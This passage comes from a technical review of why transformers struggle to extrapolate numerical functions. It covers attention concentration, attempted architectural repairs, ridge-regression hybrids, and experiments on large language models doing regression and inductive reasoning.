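Larger inputs can widen the gaps between scores. In the first section, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a larger query multiplies those scores by five, to 10, 5 and 0, the first weight rises to 0.99. Normalisation inside the layers limits this effect but evidently does not prevent it. When Naim, Bolte and Asher gave increasingly large queries to their model for lines, the gap between the two highest scores in the first layer increased sharply.

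They also measured how many positions the query effectively uses, with the formula

effective context = 1 / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Equal weights on n positions give n, and a weight of 1 on a single position gives 1. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give about 1.9, so those three positions count as roughly two. In the first layer of the model for lines, the average effective context fell to about 1.8 when the queries came from the range −9 to 9. The prompt still held all its examples, but the heads were drawing on very few of them. (In these models the input and the output of an example occupy separate positions, so 1.8 positions amount to less than one full example.)

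For very large queries, a calculation shows how the examples drop out. Take a single attention layer without normalisation or positional encodings, in which each number is represented by that number times a fixed vector. A large query x then has a score of αx² with itself and αxxⱼ with any other number xⱼ in the prompt, where α depends on the head's weights. If α is positive, x² eventually outgrows everything else and the head attends only to the query. If α is negative and x is positive, the head attends only to the smallest number in the prompt. Adding up the heads gives an output close to

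xa + b

where the vector a depends on the weights and the length of the prompt, but not on the examples. Only b depends on the examples, and it does not grow with x.

A final normalisation, if there is one, removes the overall size of this vector, so for very large x only the direction of a matters. The prediction then settles at the same value whether the examples came from 2x + 1 or from 5x. This explains, as the bound alone does not, why predictions approach particular values instead of moving around below the limit. These values need not be near the largest outputs in training. In a version of the line model with more complex input and output maps, the predictions settled at −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones, although outputs in training ranged from −2 to 2. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier conjecture that the limits are memorised extremes.

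The evidence that concentrated attention causes the main failure is weaker. The effective context of 1.8 comes from a test where only the query moved outside the training range. In the test with larger coefficients, the queries stayed between −1 and 1, so the measurement does not show how concentrated attention was there.

### Repairs that did not work

If concentrated attention caused the error, spreading the weights more evenly should reduce it. Naim, Bolte and Asher divided all the scores in a trained model by a number T before computing the weights. With T = 2, the error on lines at σ = 10 was 29.99, slightly worse than before, and with T so large that all the weights were equal, it was 40.75. They then trained new models with flatter attention and with several other types of attention. The table compares these changes with some of their others, all tested on lines. For comparison, always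 answering zero gives an error of about 44 at σ = 10.

| Model, trained from scratch | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 27.06 |
| No final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 35.98 |
| Final normalisation with a larger fixed scale | 0.000009 | 38.68 |
| Two attention layers only | 0.00 | 39.17 |
| Flatter attention | 0.000007 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 29.71 |
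| Sparsemax attention | 0.0001 | 32.93 |
| Entmax attention | 0.000004 | 28.06 |
| CosFormer-style attention | 0.000007 | 37.50 |
| No attention and no normalisation | 0.00007 | 41.92 |

Sparsemax and entmax, which can give some positions a weight of exactly zero, did not help, and neither did CosFormer-style attention, which replaces the usual exponentials with a different function. Changes to the training did not help either. Longer training brought no improvement after a certain point. Teaching the model constant functions and lines through the origin separately, in the hope that it would combine them, gave an error of 0.11 even at σ = 1.

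Linear attention has no exponentials, so the argument about score gaps doesn't apply to it, yet its error is almost the same as the standard transformer's. The second mechanism therefore cannot be necessary for the failure, and the retrained model shows that the first isn't necessary either.

The model in the last row of the table is not a transformer. It passes each example through a small network, averages the results, and gives the average and the query to another small network. It has neither of the two proposed bottlenecks, yet it does nearly as badly as always answering zero. This control suggests that much of the trouble is not specific to transformers, even though the study's title presents it as an explanation of why transformers struggle.

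*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* independently found the same brittleness. Its 12-layer transformer learned linear functions with five inputs from 20 examples. When the outputs became ten times as large, the squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million, while a fixed number of gradient descent steps stayed about as precise as before. The paper explains the failure differently, tracing it to multiplication, which every method of fitting a line requires. Small transformers learned to copy numbers between positions and apply linear maps with high precision, but even an eight-layer model multiplied numbers imprecisely. The paper also proves that a single-head layer of ordinary attention cannot square every number exactly.

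Imprecise multiplication may well explain part of the failure, but it cannot explain all of it. Linear attention multiplies exactly and can carry out gradient descent with suitable weights, yet the version that Naim, Bolte and Asher trained still failed. Ordinary training on small coefficients did not find those weights.

The common factor may be the training data. Coefficients between −1 and 1 don't determine what a network should do with larger ones, just as even numbers didn't determine the last digit in Marcus's test. Many settings of the weights are almost perfect inside the training range but differ outside it. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that can repeat its computation several times before it answers. More repetitions made it behave more like a general gradient descent solver and improved its results outside the training distribution, even when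 its error within that distribution was already zero. A training error of zero is therefore little evidence of which solution a network has learned. Naim, Bolte and Asher did obtain good results with a hybrid, but it has a built-in fitting rule and so belongs with the redesigned models in the next section.

### Which models the results apply to

The largest model in these studies had only 38 million parameters, and Naim, Bolte and Asher conceded in the workshop version that larger ones "may very well exhibit less drastic limitations". In the first study, adding layers reduced the errors but did not remove the boundary values. When a readout follows a final normalisation, its output is limited however many parameters the model has, although more parameters could raise the limit or change what the model does below it. We cannot infer from these experiments how a model a thousand times larger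 would perform with the same training.

The theorem also applies only to models that produce their answer as a single number. A language model's final normalisation instead limits the scores of the possible tokens, and the model can express a larger number by producing more tokens. To answer 2,001, for example, it produces 2, 0, 0 and 1 in turn, and no single step involves a large quantity.

Some researchers train models to write numerical predictions this way. One format, described in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025), writes 1.23 as a plus sign, the digits 1, 2 and 3, and an exponent of −2. The same digits with an exponent of 6 mean 123 million, so the model doesn't need to scale its outputs to a fixed range. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) finds that such models can match or beat those with a single-number readout on ordinary prediction tasks.

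*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) compared ways of predicting scores on different scales. Its models predicted scores for neural network designs from three collections, with scores of roughly 80 to 100 in one, around 50 in another and between 0 and 1 in the third. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.48 for a single-number readout, 0.72 when the researchers first rescaled each collection's scores to run from 0 to 1, and 0.80 for a model that wrote digits. A model that writes digits can produce numbers outside the ranges it was trained on, but this result does not show that those numbers would be correct, because all three ranges were present in training.

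Goddard and colleagues found that varied training lets transformers fit functions far from those they trained on. This is also compatible with the failures on larger coefficients, because the functions in their main tests pointed in new directions but were no larger than those in training. When the researchers tried coefficient vectors of other lengths, models trained on a sufficiently varied set of directions generalised perfectly to vectors shorter than those in training, but the researchers claim no such success for longer ones. A transformer can evidently learn a procedure that works for every direction but still depends on the size of the numbers.

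The failure on negative inputs is also consistent with this explanation. A single input has only two directions from zero, positive and negative, and training on inputs between 0 and 1 covers only the positive one.

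## Transformers redesigned to extrapolate

Small changes to attention, normalisation and training did not produce a transformer that could fit lines of any steepness. Some researchers have made larger changes that build a preference for certain functions into the network. This may make the network less general, because designing it around one kind of function could make it worse at others.

### A network that receives only differences

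In *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, Segert and Cohen borrowed two biases from models of human cognition. The first, the relational bottleneck, comes from networks for visual reasoning. Such a network might be trained to tell "same" from "different" on pictures of stars and then tested on pictures of circles. It computes how similar each pair of pictures is and passes only these similarities to the part that learns the rule, so that part cannot depend on what stars look like.

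The usual measures of similarity work badly for single numbers. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so it can't distinguish one positive number from another. The dot product multiplies the two values, which would make 100 and 200 more similar than 1 and 1.1. Segert and Cohen therefore used the signed difference between the two values.

For the sequence 3, 5, 7, the network receives the differences 5 − 3 = 2, 7 − 3 = 4 and 7 − 5 = 2, each with the positions of its two values. The sequence 103, 105, 107 gives the same input, so the network has to treat both sequences the same way. The network then predicts the next row of differences, between the unknown fourth value and each of the known ones. The correct row is 6, 4, 2. Adding the known values back gives 3 + 6, 5 + 4 and 7 + 2, all equal to 9. For the shifted sequence, the same row gives 109, even if the training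 data contained no number above 10.

In practice the estimates differ slightly. If the network predicts 5.5, 4.1 and 2.1, the estimates are 8.5, 9.1 and 9.1. The model outputs the median, 9.1, and uses the standard deviation of the estimates, about 0.35, as a measure of its uncertainty.

The bottleneck removes the effect of adding a constant but not of multiplying by a constant. The sequence 30, 50, 70 has differences of 20, 40 and 20, ten times those of 3, 5, 7. For a line f(x) = ax + b, the design handles a large b but not a large a, so a steep line could still cause the problem described in the previous section. The design also needs more computation, because attention compares every difference with every other, and there are 190 differences for twenty points and 780 for forty.

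### A preference for nearby points

The second bias comes from the 2022 model of human function learning in which Segert and Cohen predicted each value from the L values before it:

f(i) = w₁f(i − 1) + w₂f(i − 2) + … + w_L f(i − L)

The learner estimates the weights from the visible part of the curve. A formula that uses two earlier values is often enough. With weights of 2 and −1, the formula continues any straight line, so the value after 5 and 7 is 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. With weights of 1 and −1, it continues any wave that repeats every six points, such as 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1.

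The window length L may also explain why people's choices differed in the experiment on rough and smooth curves. A simulated learner with L = 5 mostly chose continuations as rough as the original curve, while one with L = 40 chose ones that were too smooth. Short windows best described the people who matched the roughness, and longer windows best described the nine who smoothed too much. The model fitted 41 of the 43 people better than a Gaussian process did.

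To give a transformer a similar preference, Segert and Cohen multiplied each attention weight by a factor that depends on t, the horizontal distance between the two points:

F(t) = (1 − s(t/b − a)) / (1 − s(−a)), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The factor is 1 at distance 0 and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With a = 3 and b = 2, it is 0.52 at a distance of six points and 0.05 at twelve. Training adjusts a and b, so the network can learn the width of the window.

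### What the two biases achieved

Each training curve had 20 evenly spaced points. A third of the curves were lines with slopes between −0.1 and 0.1, a third were sinusoids that repeated every 5 to 12 points, and a third were random smooth curves drawn from a Gaussian process. All had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Segert and Cohen trained three copies of each 12-layer model on 320,000 curves. They then had the models extend 2,500 new curves by ten points, adding each prediction to the input for the next. The table gives the mean squared errors.

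| Model | Lines | Sinusoids | Smooth curves | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 | 0.545 |
| Learned window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 | 0.415 |
| Relational bottleneck | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 | 0.401 |
| Both | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 | 0.365 |

The relational bottleneck reduced the error on all three families. The window alone cut the error on sinusoids by about three quarters and nearly halved it on smooth curves, but more than tripled it on lines.

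Noise probably explains the window's failure on lines. The slopes were at most 0.1 per step, no larger than the typical noise, so two neighbouring points give very little information about the slope. Ten steps ahead, noise alone gives an expected squared error of about 2.2 for a line extended through the last two points, compared with 0.03 for one through the first and last of the 20 points. Extrapolating lines therefore requires distant points, whereas on the smooth curves distant points carry almost no information about what comes next. The window also made the model less like people, who, as Segert and Cohen point out, extrapolate lines more accurately than waves.

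Segert and Cohen conclude that the two biases work best together, but the evidence is weak. The combined model did worse than the window alone on both sinusoids and smooth curves. Segert and Cohen also describe the test curves as evenly split among the three families, yet the overall errors do not match the plain averages of the errors for each family. Those averages are nearly equal, at 0.411 for the window and 0.406 for the combination.

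Some of the errors are also large in absolute terms. Always answering zero would give an error of about 1 on the smooth curves, and only the model with the window alone did better. On the lines, least squares would have an error of at most about 0.014, while the best transformer's error was 0.069. The combined model's average uncertainty estimate was too low on smooth curves (0.60, where the ideal was 0.80), so it was overconfident there, and too high on sinusoids (0.24, where the ideal was 0.10).

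Only the positions of the predicted points, 21 to 30, lay outside the training range. Segert and Cohen report no tests with steeper lines or longer waves, so their results do not show whether the redesign fixes the failure on large coefficients. The even spacing also limits the results. The weighted-sum model relies on "the previous value", one step back, which has no clear meaning for scattered inputs. Continuing an evenly spaced curve is also easier than learning separate doses or fitting randomly placed points, because the order of the points shows much of the pattern.

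### Units built for arithmetic

An older approach is to give the network the operations of arithmetic. After their networks failed to copy numbers outside the training range, Trask and colleagues designed two new units in 2018. The first, the neural accumulator (NAC), outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, with each weight computed as

w = tanh(p) · s(q)

where training adjusts p and q, and s is the same S-shaped function as above. This form pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, so the unit tends to add and subtract its inputs without rescaling them.

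The second, the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), has an accumulator and a parallel path that applies the same operation to the logarithms of the inputs. Adding logarithms and exponentiating the result multiplies the original numbers, so exp(log 6 + log 7) = 42. A learned gate sets how much of each path to use.

Trask and colleagues tested these units on tasks where the network had to add up parts of its input to get two quantities, a and b, and then combine them. The table gives errors outside the training range, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100.

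| Task | Ordinary network | NAC | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 10.1 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| a² | 47.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| a / b | 37.2 | 61.3 | 0.7 |

The accumulator was perfect at addition but worse than an ordinary network at multiplication, even inside the training range (an error of 21.4 against 3.2). The NALU did well at both because its designers had built both operations into it. But when the inputs arrived one at a time, its error on division was above 999, against 95.6 for an LSTM. Trask and colleagues attribute this to very small denominators, which greatly amplify slight errors.

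The NALU's extra flexibility also made it less accurate at plain addition. In another test, networks trained to add up ten handwritten digits were then tested on adding up 1,000. The average error was 57 with the accumulator, 249 with the NALU and 8,812 with an LSTM. Both modules also fail on some simple functions because of their formulas. A stack of accumulators always turns 0 into 0, so it can never learn 2x + 1. The NALU's multiplication path uses absolute values, so it computes −2 × 3 as 6.

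### A gentler scoring rule

The arithmetic units favour particular operations. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) made a more general change by replacing the exponential in attention, because attention tends to put nearly all its weight on one position when the numbers are large. When they gave a standard model examples of f(x) = x in which the first input was 100 and the second −1.09, it predicted 2.15 for an input of 0.78.

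In place of e^z, their rule (scaled signed averaging, or SSA) turns a score z into

(1 + b|z|)ⁿ if z is positive, and 1/(1 + b|z|)ⁿ if z is negative

and then divides by the total, as usual. Training sets b and n. In the previous section, multiplying scores of 2, 1 and 0 by five raised the largest attention weight from 0.67 to 0.99. With b = 1 and n = 2, the new rule gives the original scores weights of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the larger scores weights of 0.77, 0.23 and 0.01. However large the scores become, the second position keeps about a fifth of the weight. If b is very small and n very large, the rule comes close to the ordinary exponential for positive scores, so a head can still focus sharply when that helps.

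With this rule, a 12-layer model had much lower errors on lines with large coefficients than the standard version, and also did better than models with any other scoring rule tested. It was also better at judging whether every number in a list was positive, where one large number can dominate the standard model's answer. But it still did poorly when the inputs and the functions both differed strongly from training. Naim, Bhar and colleagues attribute this to a more basic problem, which is that attention tends to treat larger numbers as more relevant. The failure of linear attention also suggests that a better scoring rule alone can't fully solve the problem.

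Naim, Bhar and colleagues also tested the new rule on language. They trained two language models with 114 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text, one with the new rule and one with the standard rule. The model with the new rule had lower perplexity (19.7 versus 21.9) and scored higher on every benchmark they tried. This is encouraging for a change first tested on lists of numbers, but the evidence comes from only one pair of small models.

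Smaller models trained on speech to children, with n fixed in advance, gave less uniform results, and even a mild bias in attention could help with one grammatical pattern and hurt with another. With n = 2, accuracy on subject–verb agreement across an intervening phrase rose from 56 to 66 per cent, but accuracy on superlative quantifiers fell from 71 to 65 per cent. With n = 1.5, accuracy on the quantifiers rose to 84 per cent.

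### Building in the fitting rule

The most successful repair for large coefficients takes the fitting away from the transformer. In the hybrid that Naim, Bolte and Asher built, a 12-layer transformer receives only the inputs x and turns each into 16 numbers, called features. The model adds a constant feature and then uses ridge regression to find the combination of features that best matches the example outputs. If the rows of the matrix Ψ hold the features of the examples and y holds their outputs, the fitted coefficients are

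w = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀy, with λ = 0.001

and the prediction is the same weighted sum of the query's features. The outputs enter only through this formula. If all of them become ten times as large, so does every prediction, whatever the transformer has learned.

After training on coefficients between −1 and 1, the hybrid had a mean squared error of 0.08 on lines with coefficients up to 10, compared with 27.06 for the standard transformer. Within the training range it was less accurate (0.0007 against 0.000009). But its error relative to the size of the outputs hardly changed as the coefficients grew.

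This success is weak evidence about the transformer, since ridge regression needs only x itself as a feature to fit a straight line. The guarantee also covers only the outputs. The inputs still pass through a trained network, and the formula doesn't ensure that the network produces useful features for an input of 1,000 when the training inputs went no higher than 1. Naim, Bolte and Asher acknowledge that in many real applications nobody knows the right fitting rule in advance.

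Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, build less structure into the model. Their method learns how functions change into one another, then applies such a change to a familiar function to predict a new one. Suppose a network has learned the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds of 30 to 60 and must predict the path at 65. It takes the known path at 60 and applies the change for an extra 5, which it has learned from pairs such as 50 and 55. This applies the idea of the relational bottleneck to whole functions instead of single values.

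They tested the method with ordinary feed-forward networks on functions whose parameters lay outside the training range. The mean squared error fell from 0.28 to 0.05 on waves with a trend, from 2.86 to 1.53 on cubics, and from about 120,000 to 733 on quadratics. The standard network did almost as badly on quadratics even when given the true parameters, so identifying the function was not its main problem.

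The remaining errors are not surprising, because a change of a familiar size can have an effect that did not occur in training. On level ground and without air resistance, a cannonball's range is proportional to the square of its speed. Raising the speed from 55 to 60 adds 575 to its square, and raising it from 60 to 65 adds 625, which is more than any increase of 5 added in training. Ousherovitch and Wang call their method "not a universal, black-box solution", because it works only if the new function is a known function plus a kind of change that occurred in training.

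### Does extrapolation require exact operations?

All these designs depend on structure that a person chose. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. A close approximation is not enough, they say, because its small errors grow where the data no longer constrain it.

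The main example is a network that replaces negative values with zero, which can only produce functions made of straight pieces. Trained on x² between −3 and 3, it continues beyond 3 with a slope of about 6, which gives roughly 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. But the same kind of network can learn |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, and continue it almost perfectly. The training data must also reveal the whole rule. A network trained on three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other 47, although it could represent all 50.

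Rocha and colleagues add that a prediction is limited by every fitted component it passes through. In the ridge hybrid, the outputs go through an exact formula, so their scale does not harm the predictions, but the inputs go through a trained network, so their scale still can.

The argument is less convincing as a general account of learning. The identity function is a single straight line, yet the PReLU networks of Trask and colleagues did not learn to extend it, so training does not always find the right structure even when it is available. People also do not need exactness to extrapolate, as the bar-length experiment showed. If the aim is to learn functions as humans do, exact operations may make the learner too accurate.

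Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, propose a system built entirely from exact operations. It stores a value F in a role R, such as the subject of a sentence, by computing

R ⊕ shift(F)

Here shift moves the digits of a binary string, and ⊕ compares two strings place by place, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the role is 1010 and the value is 0011, shifting the value one place to the left gives 0110, and applying ⊕ to that and the role gives 1100. To recover the value, the system applies ⊕ to 1100 and 1010, which gives 0110, then shifts it one place to the right to get 0011. This works for every string, including those the system has not encountered before, so it avoids the trouble that trained networks have with new symbols.

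Chuma and colleagues argue that this one operation meets Marcus's requirements for a mind that manipulates symbols, but they report no cognitive experiments and no comparison with language models on language tasks. Exact storage also doesn't explain how a system would learn a function from examples. Both rules that fit the even numbers in Marcus's test are exact, so the system would still need an inductive bias to choose between them.

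## Large language models given number pairs

The redesigned networks get their inductive biases from their designers, but a large language model gets its biases mainly from text. Nobody chose that text with number pairs in mind, so researchers have to find out by experiment which kinds of functions the model tends to infer.

The earliest of these experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 was given input-output pairs from up to five functions in one prompt and asked to predict the output for a new input. Its predictions were biased towards increasing functions, as people's are, though examples in the prompt could shift this bias. According to Akata and colleagues, Vacareanu and others found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could beat some standard statistical methods on certain nonlinear problems. These results showed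 that a model trained on text can do regression, which surprised some people.

### Random functions and two yardsticks

Akata and colleagues wanted to know how close such predictions come to the best possible ones. They drew 200 functions from each of four Gaussian processes. Two used the radial kernel, which produces very smooth curves, and two used the Matérn-½ kernel, which produces jagged ones. With a length scale of 1, the outputs for two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of about 0.995 under the radial kernel and 0.905 under the Matérn kernel. The study also used a length scale of 8, which keeps outputs correlated over longer distances.

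The prompt included an instruction to give a best estimate "and only that", so the model could not reason in writing first. The example inputs and the new input were random numbers between 0 and 29. The new input occasionally fell just outside the range of the examples, but otherwise this was a test of interpolation.

One yardstick was Gaussian process regression on the same examples. If it has the right kernel and noise level, no other method can have a lower average error. The other yardstick was to copy the output of the closest example, which is roughly what a model would achieve if it only looked up a similar input in the prompt. With 49 examples, the closest one is about 0.3 away on average. If it is at distance d, the difference between the two noisy outputs has the variance

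V(d) = 2σ_f² + 2σ_ε² − 2k(d)

where σ_f² is the variance of the function values, σ_ε² is the variance of the noise and k is the kernel. The average absolute error is then √(2V(d)/π).

The errors of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model generally approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below those of copying. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better, with no significant difference between them. On functions with a short length scale, the models beat Gaussian process regression when there were few examples. That should be impossible on average if the regression has exactly the right settings, so either its settings were not exactly right or the difference was due to chance.

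Copying may be very easy to beat, however. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the function values and the noise. Even when the closest example has exactly the same input, V is 0.002 and the average error is 0.036, because both outputs are noisy. Always answering zero also gives 0.036, and a learner that knew the function perfectly would still have an error of 0.025. With these settings, a model could match or beat copying without learning anything about the function's shape. The paper's later analysis of biases assumes a function variance of 1 instead, and if the test functions also varied that much, beating copying would be a real achievement. The same doubt applies to the finding that errors were no higher with four-dimensional inputs than with one-dimensional inputs. Akata and colleagues find the models' accuracy in four dimensions particularly impressive, but the similar errors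 could also mean that there was little to learn in either case.

The result also depends on the model family. Google's Gemma 3 models did reasonably well, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters only occasionally beat copying. Two Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse than the smaller.

### Do the models expect rough functions?

Akata and colleagues used a method from psychology to measure the models' bias toward certain kinds of function. They gave the examples from each prompt to Gaussian processes with different kernels and calculated how probable the model's answer was under each kernel. For functions of one input, the answers were most probable under the Matérn-½ kernel, which favors jagged functions, and least probable under the radial basis function kernel, which favors smooth ones. This suggests that the models differ from people, who in most studies seem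 to expect smooth functions.

But the measure favours rough kernels whatever the model does. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between the examples, so it spreads its probability more widely and gives a smaller penalty to answers far from its prediction. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel predict the same value, with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, and the model's answer differs from that value by 0.2. The answer's probability density is 0.54 under the smooth kernel and 1.21 under the rough one.

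Akata and colleagues point out this problem. When they applied the method to the predictions of a Gaussian process with the radial kernel, on smooth functions, it also picked the Matérn-½ kernel. To correct for this, they assumed that every answer contains extra random error and estimated its variance from the data. In the example above, an extra variance of 0.04 changes the densities to 1.20 for the smooth kernel and 1.10 for the rough one, which reverses their order. With the correction, the language models' answers were in some cases more probable under smoother kernels. The answers still fitted short length scales better than long ones, so the models may expect functions to change quickly, but the evidence that they expect jagged functions is weak. With three or four inputs, even the uncorrected measure favoured the radial kernel.

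The researchers then tried to shift these expectations by training the models further on smooth functions with a length scale of 8, changing only a small set of added weights. They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact digits of the correct output. Reinforcement learning has the model produce several answers to each prompt, rewards each answer according to how close it is to the correct output, and makes the better answers more likely. Both methods brought the errors on new functions closer to those of Gaussian process regression.

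Supervised fine-tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on jagged functions less probable under the smooth kernel used in training, while reinforcement learning made them more probable. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning generalises better and supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise. They may be right, but a lower probability under a smooth kernel does not show that the answers got worse, because good predictions for a jagged function need not look like those for a smooth one.

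### Continuing a line to 10,000

Extrapolation far beyond the examples has received much less attention. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave a language model two points with inputs between −5 and 5 and told it whether the function was a line or a bell curve. They asked for the outputs at 40 inputs from 10 to 10,000, each in a separate prompt. For lines, the answers broadly followed the correct trend up to 10,000. For bell curves, they were correctly close to zero. The small transformers that output a single number could not have followed the lines that far, because their predictions have a fixed limit.

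Of these experiments, this one is closest to the two-point problem at the start of the report, but the prompt removed the hardest part. Once a model is told that the function is a line, it can calculate the answer from two points. Two points do not determine a bell curve, but any bell curve with its peak near the examples is practically zero at 1,000. The test was also tiny, with three functions of each kind. Lei and Cooper do not name the model, and they show its predictions only as plots, on which errors of a few per cent would be hard to see.

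In the main experiments, hints that named the correct family of functions made predictions more accurate across several models, including GPT-4o, while hints that named a wrong family made them less accurate, even though the examples were the same. Saying only that the function was not a straight line had little effect on accuracy. Warning that many functions could fit the points made repeated answers vary more, mainly where the examples were more ambiguous.

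The model's predictions also depended on whether it answered one query per prompt or a whole list at once. With a list, each answer depends on the ones before it, and the resulting curves were more coherent but fit the given points less well. The order of the examples also affected the predictions, as it did for the small transformers of Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, whereas Gaussian process regression gives the same result for any order.

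When a prompt doesn't determine the function, the models' answers reflect their biases toward certain functions. Even with no examples, the answers sometimes formed lines or steadily rising curves instead of a random scatter. When GPT-4o was given two points and told that the function was a bell curve, it often answered as if the points lay on opposite sides of the peak and rarely gave values above about 1, though the data required neither.

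Some of these expectations may be memories of particular functions. In one experiment, Lei and Cooper used GPT-4o's predictions to search for the best point of the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs. The prompt described the function only as unknown. The search did better than one guided by a Gaussian process, but the advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the best points while keeping the function's general shape.

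A model's predictions can also contradict its description of the pattern. In some trials, the predictions formed a rising line, but when asked about the pattern, the model described it as unclear or even as a falling line. Said and Fischer found the opposite in some people, who recognised the right graph but could not produce accurate numbers. Asking a language model to describe the rule is therefore an unreliable way to find out how it will extrapolate.

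### Written reasoning and code

In all these tests the models answered directly, but the strongest current models usually reason in writing first, and many can also run code. No published study appears to have given the frontier models of 2026 plain number pairs and compared their direct answers with those they reach through written reasoning or code.

The closest test is probably in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (Biggs and Willis, 2026). It used Qwen-3.6-27B, an open model, which reasoned before predicting. Each prompt contained example points and a description of the function in words. The model predicted new points one at a time, and each prediction was added to the input for the next. Given six examples from a function made of straight pieces with a sudden jump, the model had an average absolute error of 0.02.

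The language model did much worse on a wave with a rising trend. After 20 examples, its average error was 0.93, compared with 0.41 for a small network that had been trained on random curves and received no description. When the same language model predicted each point independently, its error fell to 0.44, so much of the error seems to come from feeding predictions back in. Some runs went badly wrong when the model had to predict 96 points, and most did when it had to predict 256. In the failed runs, the predictions often settled into a straight line, even when the examples did not fit one. People also tend to continue curves as straight lines, but they work from the nearest examples, whereas in some of these runs the model used only the first few. The language model reasoned before predicting in all the main tests, so they do not show whether reasoning helped.

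Older studies did make that comparison, and models often did worse when they reasoned. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems in which a model has to find a rule from examples. Most sets involved grids, symbols or made-up languages, and one involved functions of lists of numbers. Direct answers were correct about five percentage points more often than answers given after a chain of thought.

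Zheng and colleagues traced this to two causes. The models were worse at stating the correct rule than at applying it once they had it, so their written reasoning often started from a wrong rule. The extra text also lowered accuracy by separating the examples from the answer. Accuracy generally fell even when the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets between the two. On one of the made-up languages, the models gave the right final answer about 17 per cent of the time but could both state the rule and apply it correctly only about 5 per cent of the time, so many right answers came with a wrong rule. This fits the mismatch between numbers and descriptions that Lei and Cooper observed.

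Models trained to reason at length did not clearly do better than ordinary models answering directly. On three of the problem sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 per cent and o1-mini 18.7 per cent, while the ordinary models scored between 22.5 and 28.4 per cent. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four games, but also found that better-structured reasoning improved accuracy.

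Reasoning models can do more when they choose the examples themselves. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 19 models query hidden functions to work out what each function did. OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six kinds of task. It scored over 70 per cent on most of the easy functions, but its average fell below 40 per cent on some kinds of hard ones.

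The models in these comparisons are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Being able to run code would change the problem more than reasoning does. A model that can run a least-squares program will continue 2x + 1 to 1,000 without error if it chooses to fit a line. The test would then measure the model's choice of rule rather than its arithmetic.

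### Learning human biases from a model's examples

Language models have also helped to test where people's expectations come from. Lucas and colleagues had to choose the prior weights in their model of human learning by hand, because nobody could measure how common different functions are in everyday life. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues used a language model instead in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025). They had Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then generate 20 pairs of values for each, which produced about 10,000 small data sets.

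They fitted four kinds of function to every data set and recorded which fitted best, with a penalty for extra parameters. About 75 per cent of the data sets were best fitted by a linear function, 12 per cent by an exponential, 7 per cent by a quadratic and 6 per cent by a periodic function. Most of the linear functions were increasing and had an intercept near zero. Psychologists had found that people learn the more common kinds of function more easily, in the same order.

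Jagadish and colleagues then trained a small transformer on these data sets, a form of many-function training. They call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI. Its design has no parts made for function learning. At each step, the network receives the new input together with the previous correct output and turns them into a vector of length 64. Six layers follow, each with eight attention heads, and a mask hides later steps. The readout gives two numbers, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution for the output y. Training minimises the average of

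log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

apart from a constant. The network does best when μ is accurate and σ matches the size of its typical error. The researchers did not fit any part of it to human answers on function learning.

The trained network shared several human biases. Its mean squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, and it did better on functions that only rise or only fall than on those that change direction. It also interpolated more accurately than it extrapolated. These comparisons are more convincing than the network's overall accuracy. Its errors on periodic functions averaged 1.55, but Jagadish and colleagues describe the outputs as lying between −1 and 1, where always answering zero would give a mean squared error of at most 1.

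A closer comparison used an experiment by Kwantes and Neal, in which 14 people learned y = 2.2x + 30, the same line as in the bar-length experiment. Like the people, the network gave answers that were too low outside the training range, especially at the low end. The earlier theories had difficulty explaining such underestimates. Jagadish and colleagues link them to an expectation that lines pass near zero. That would explain the low end, where the true line starts at 30. It does not obviously explain the high end, since a line through zero that fits the middle of the range would be too steep and give answers too high there.

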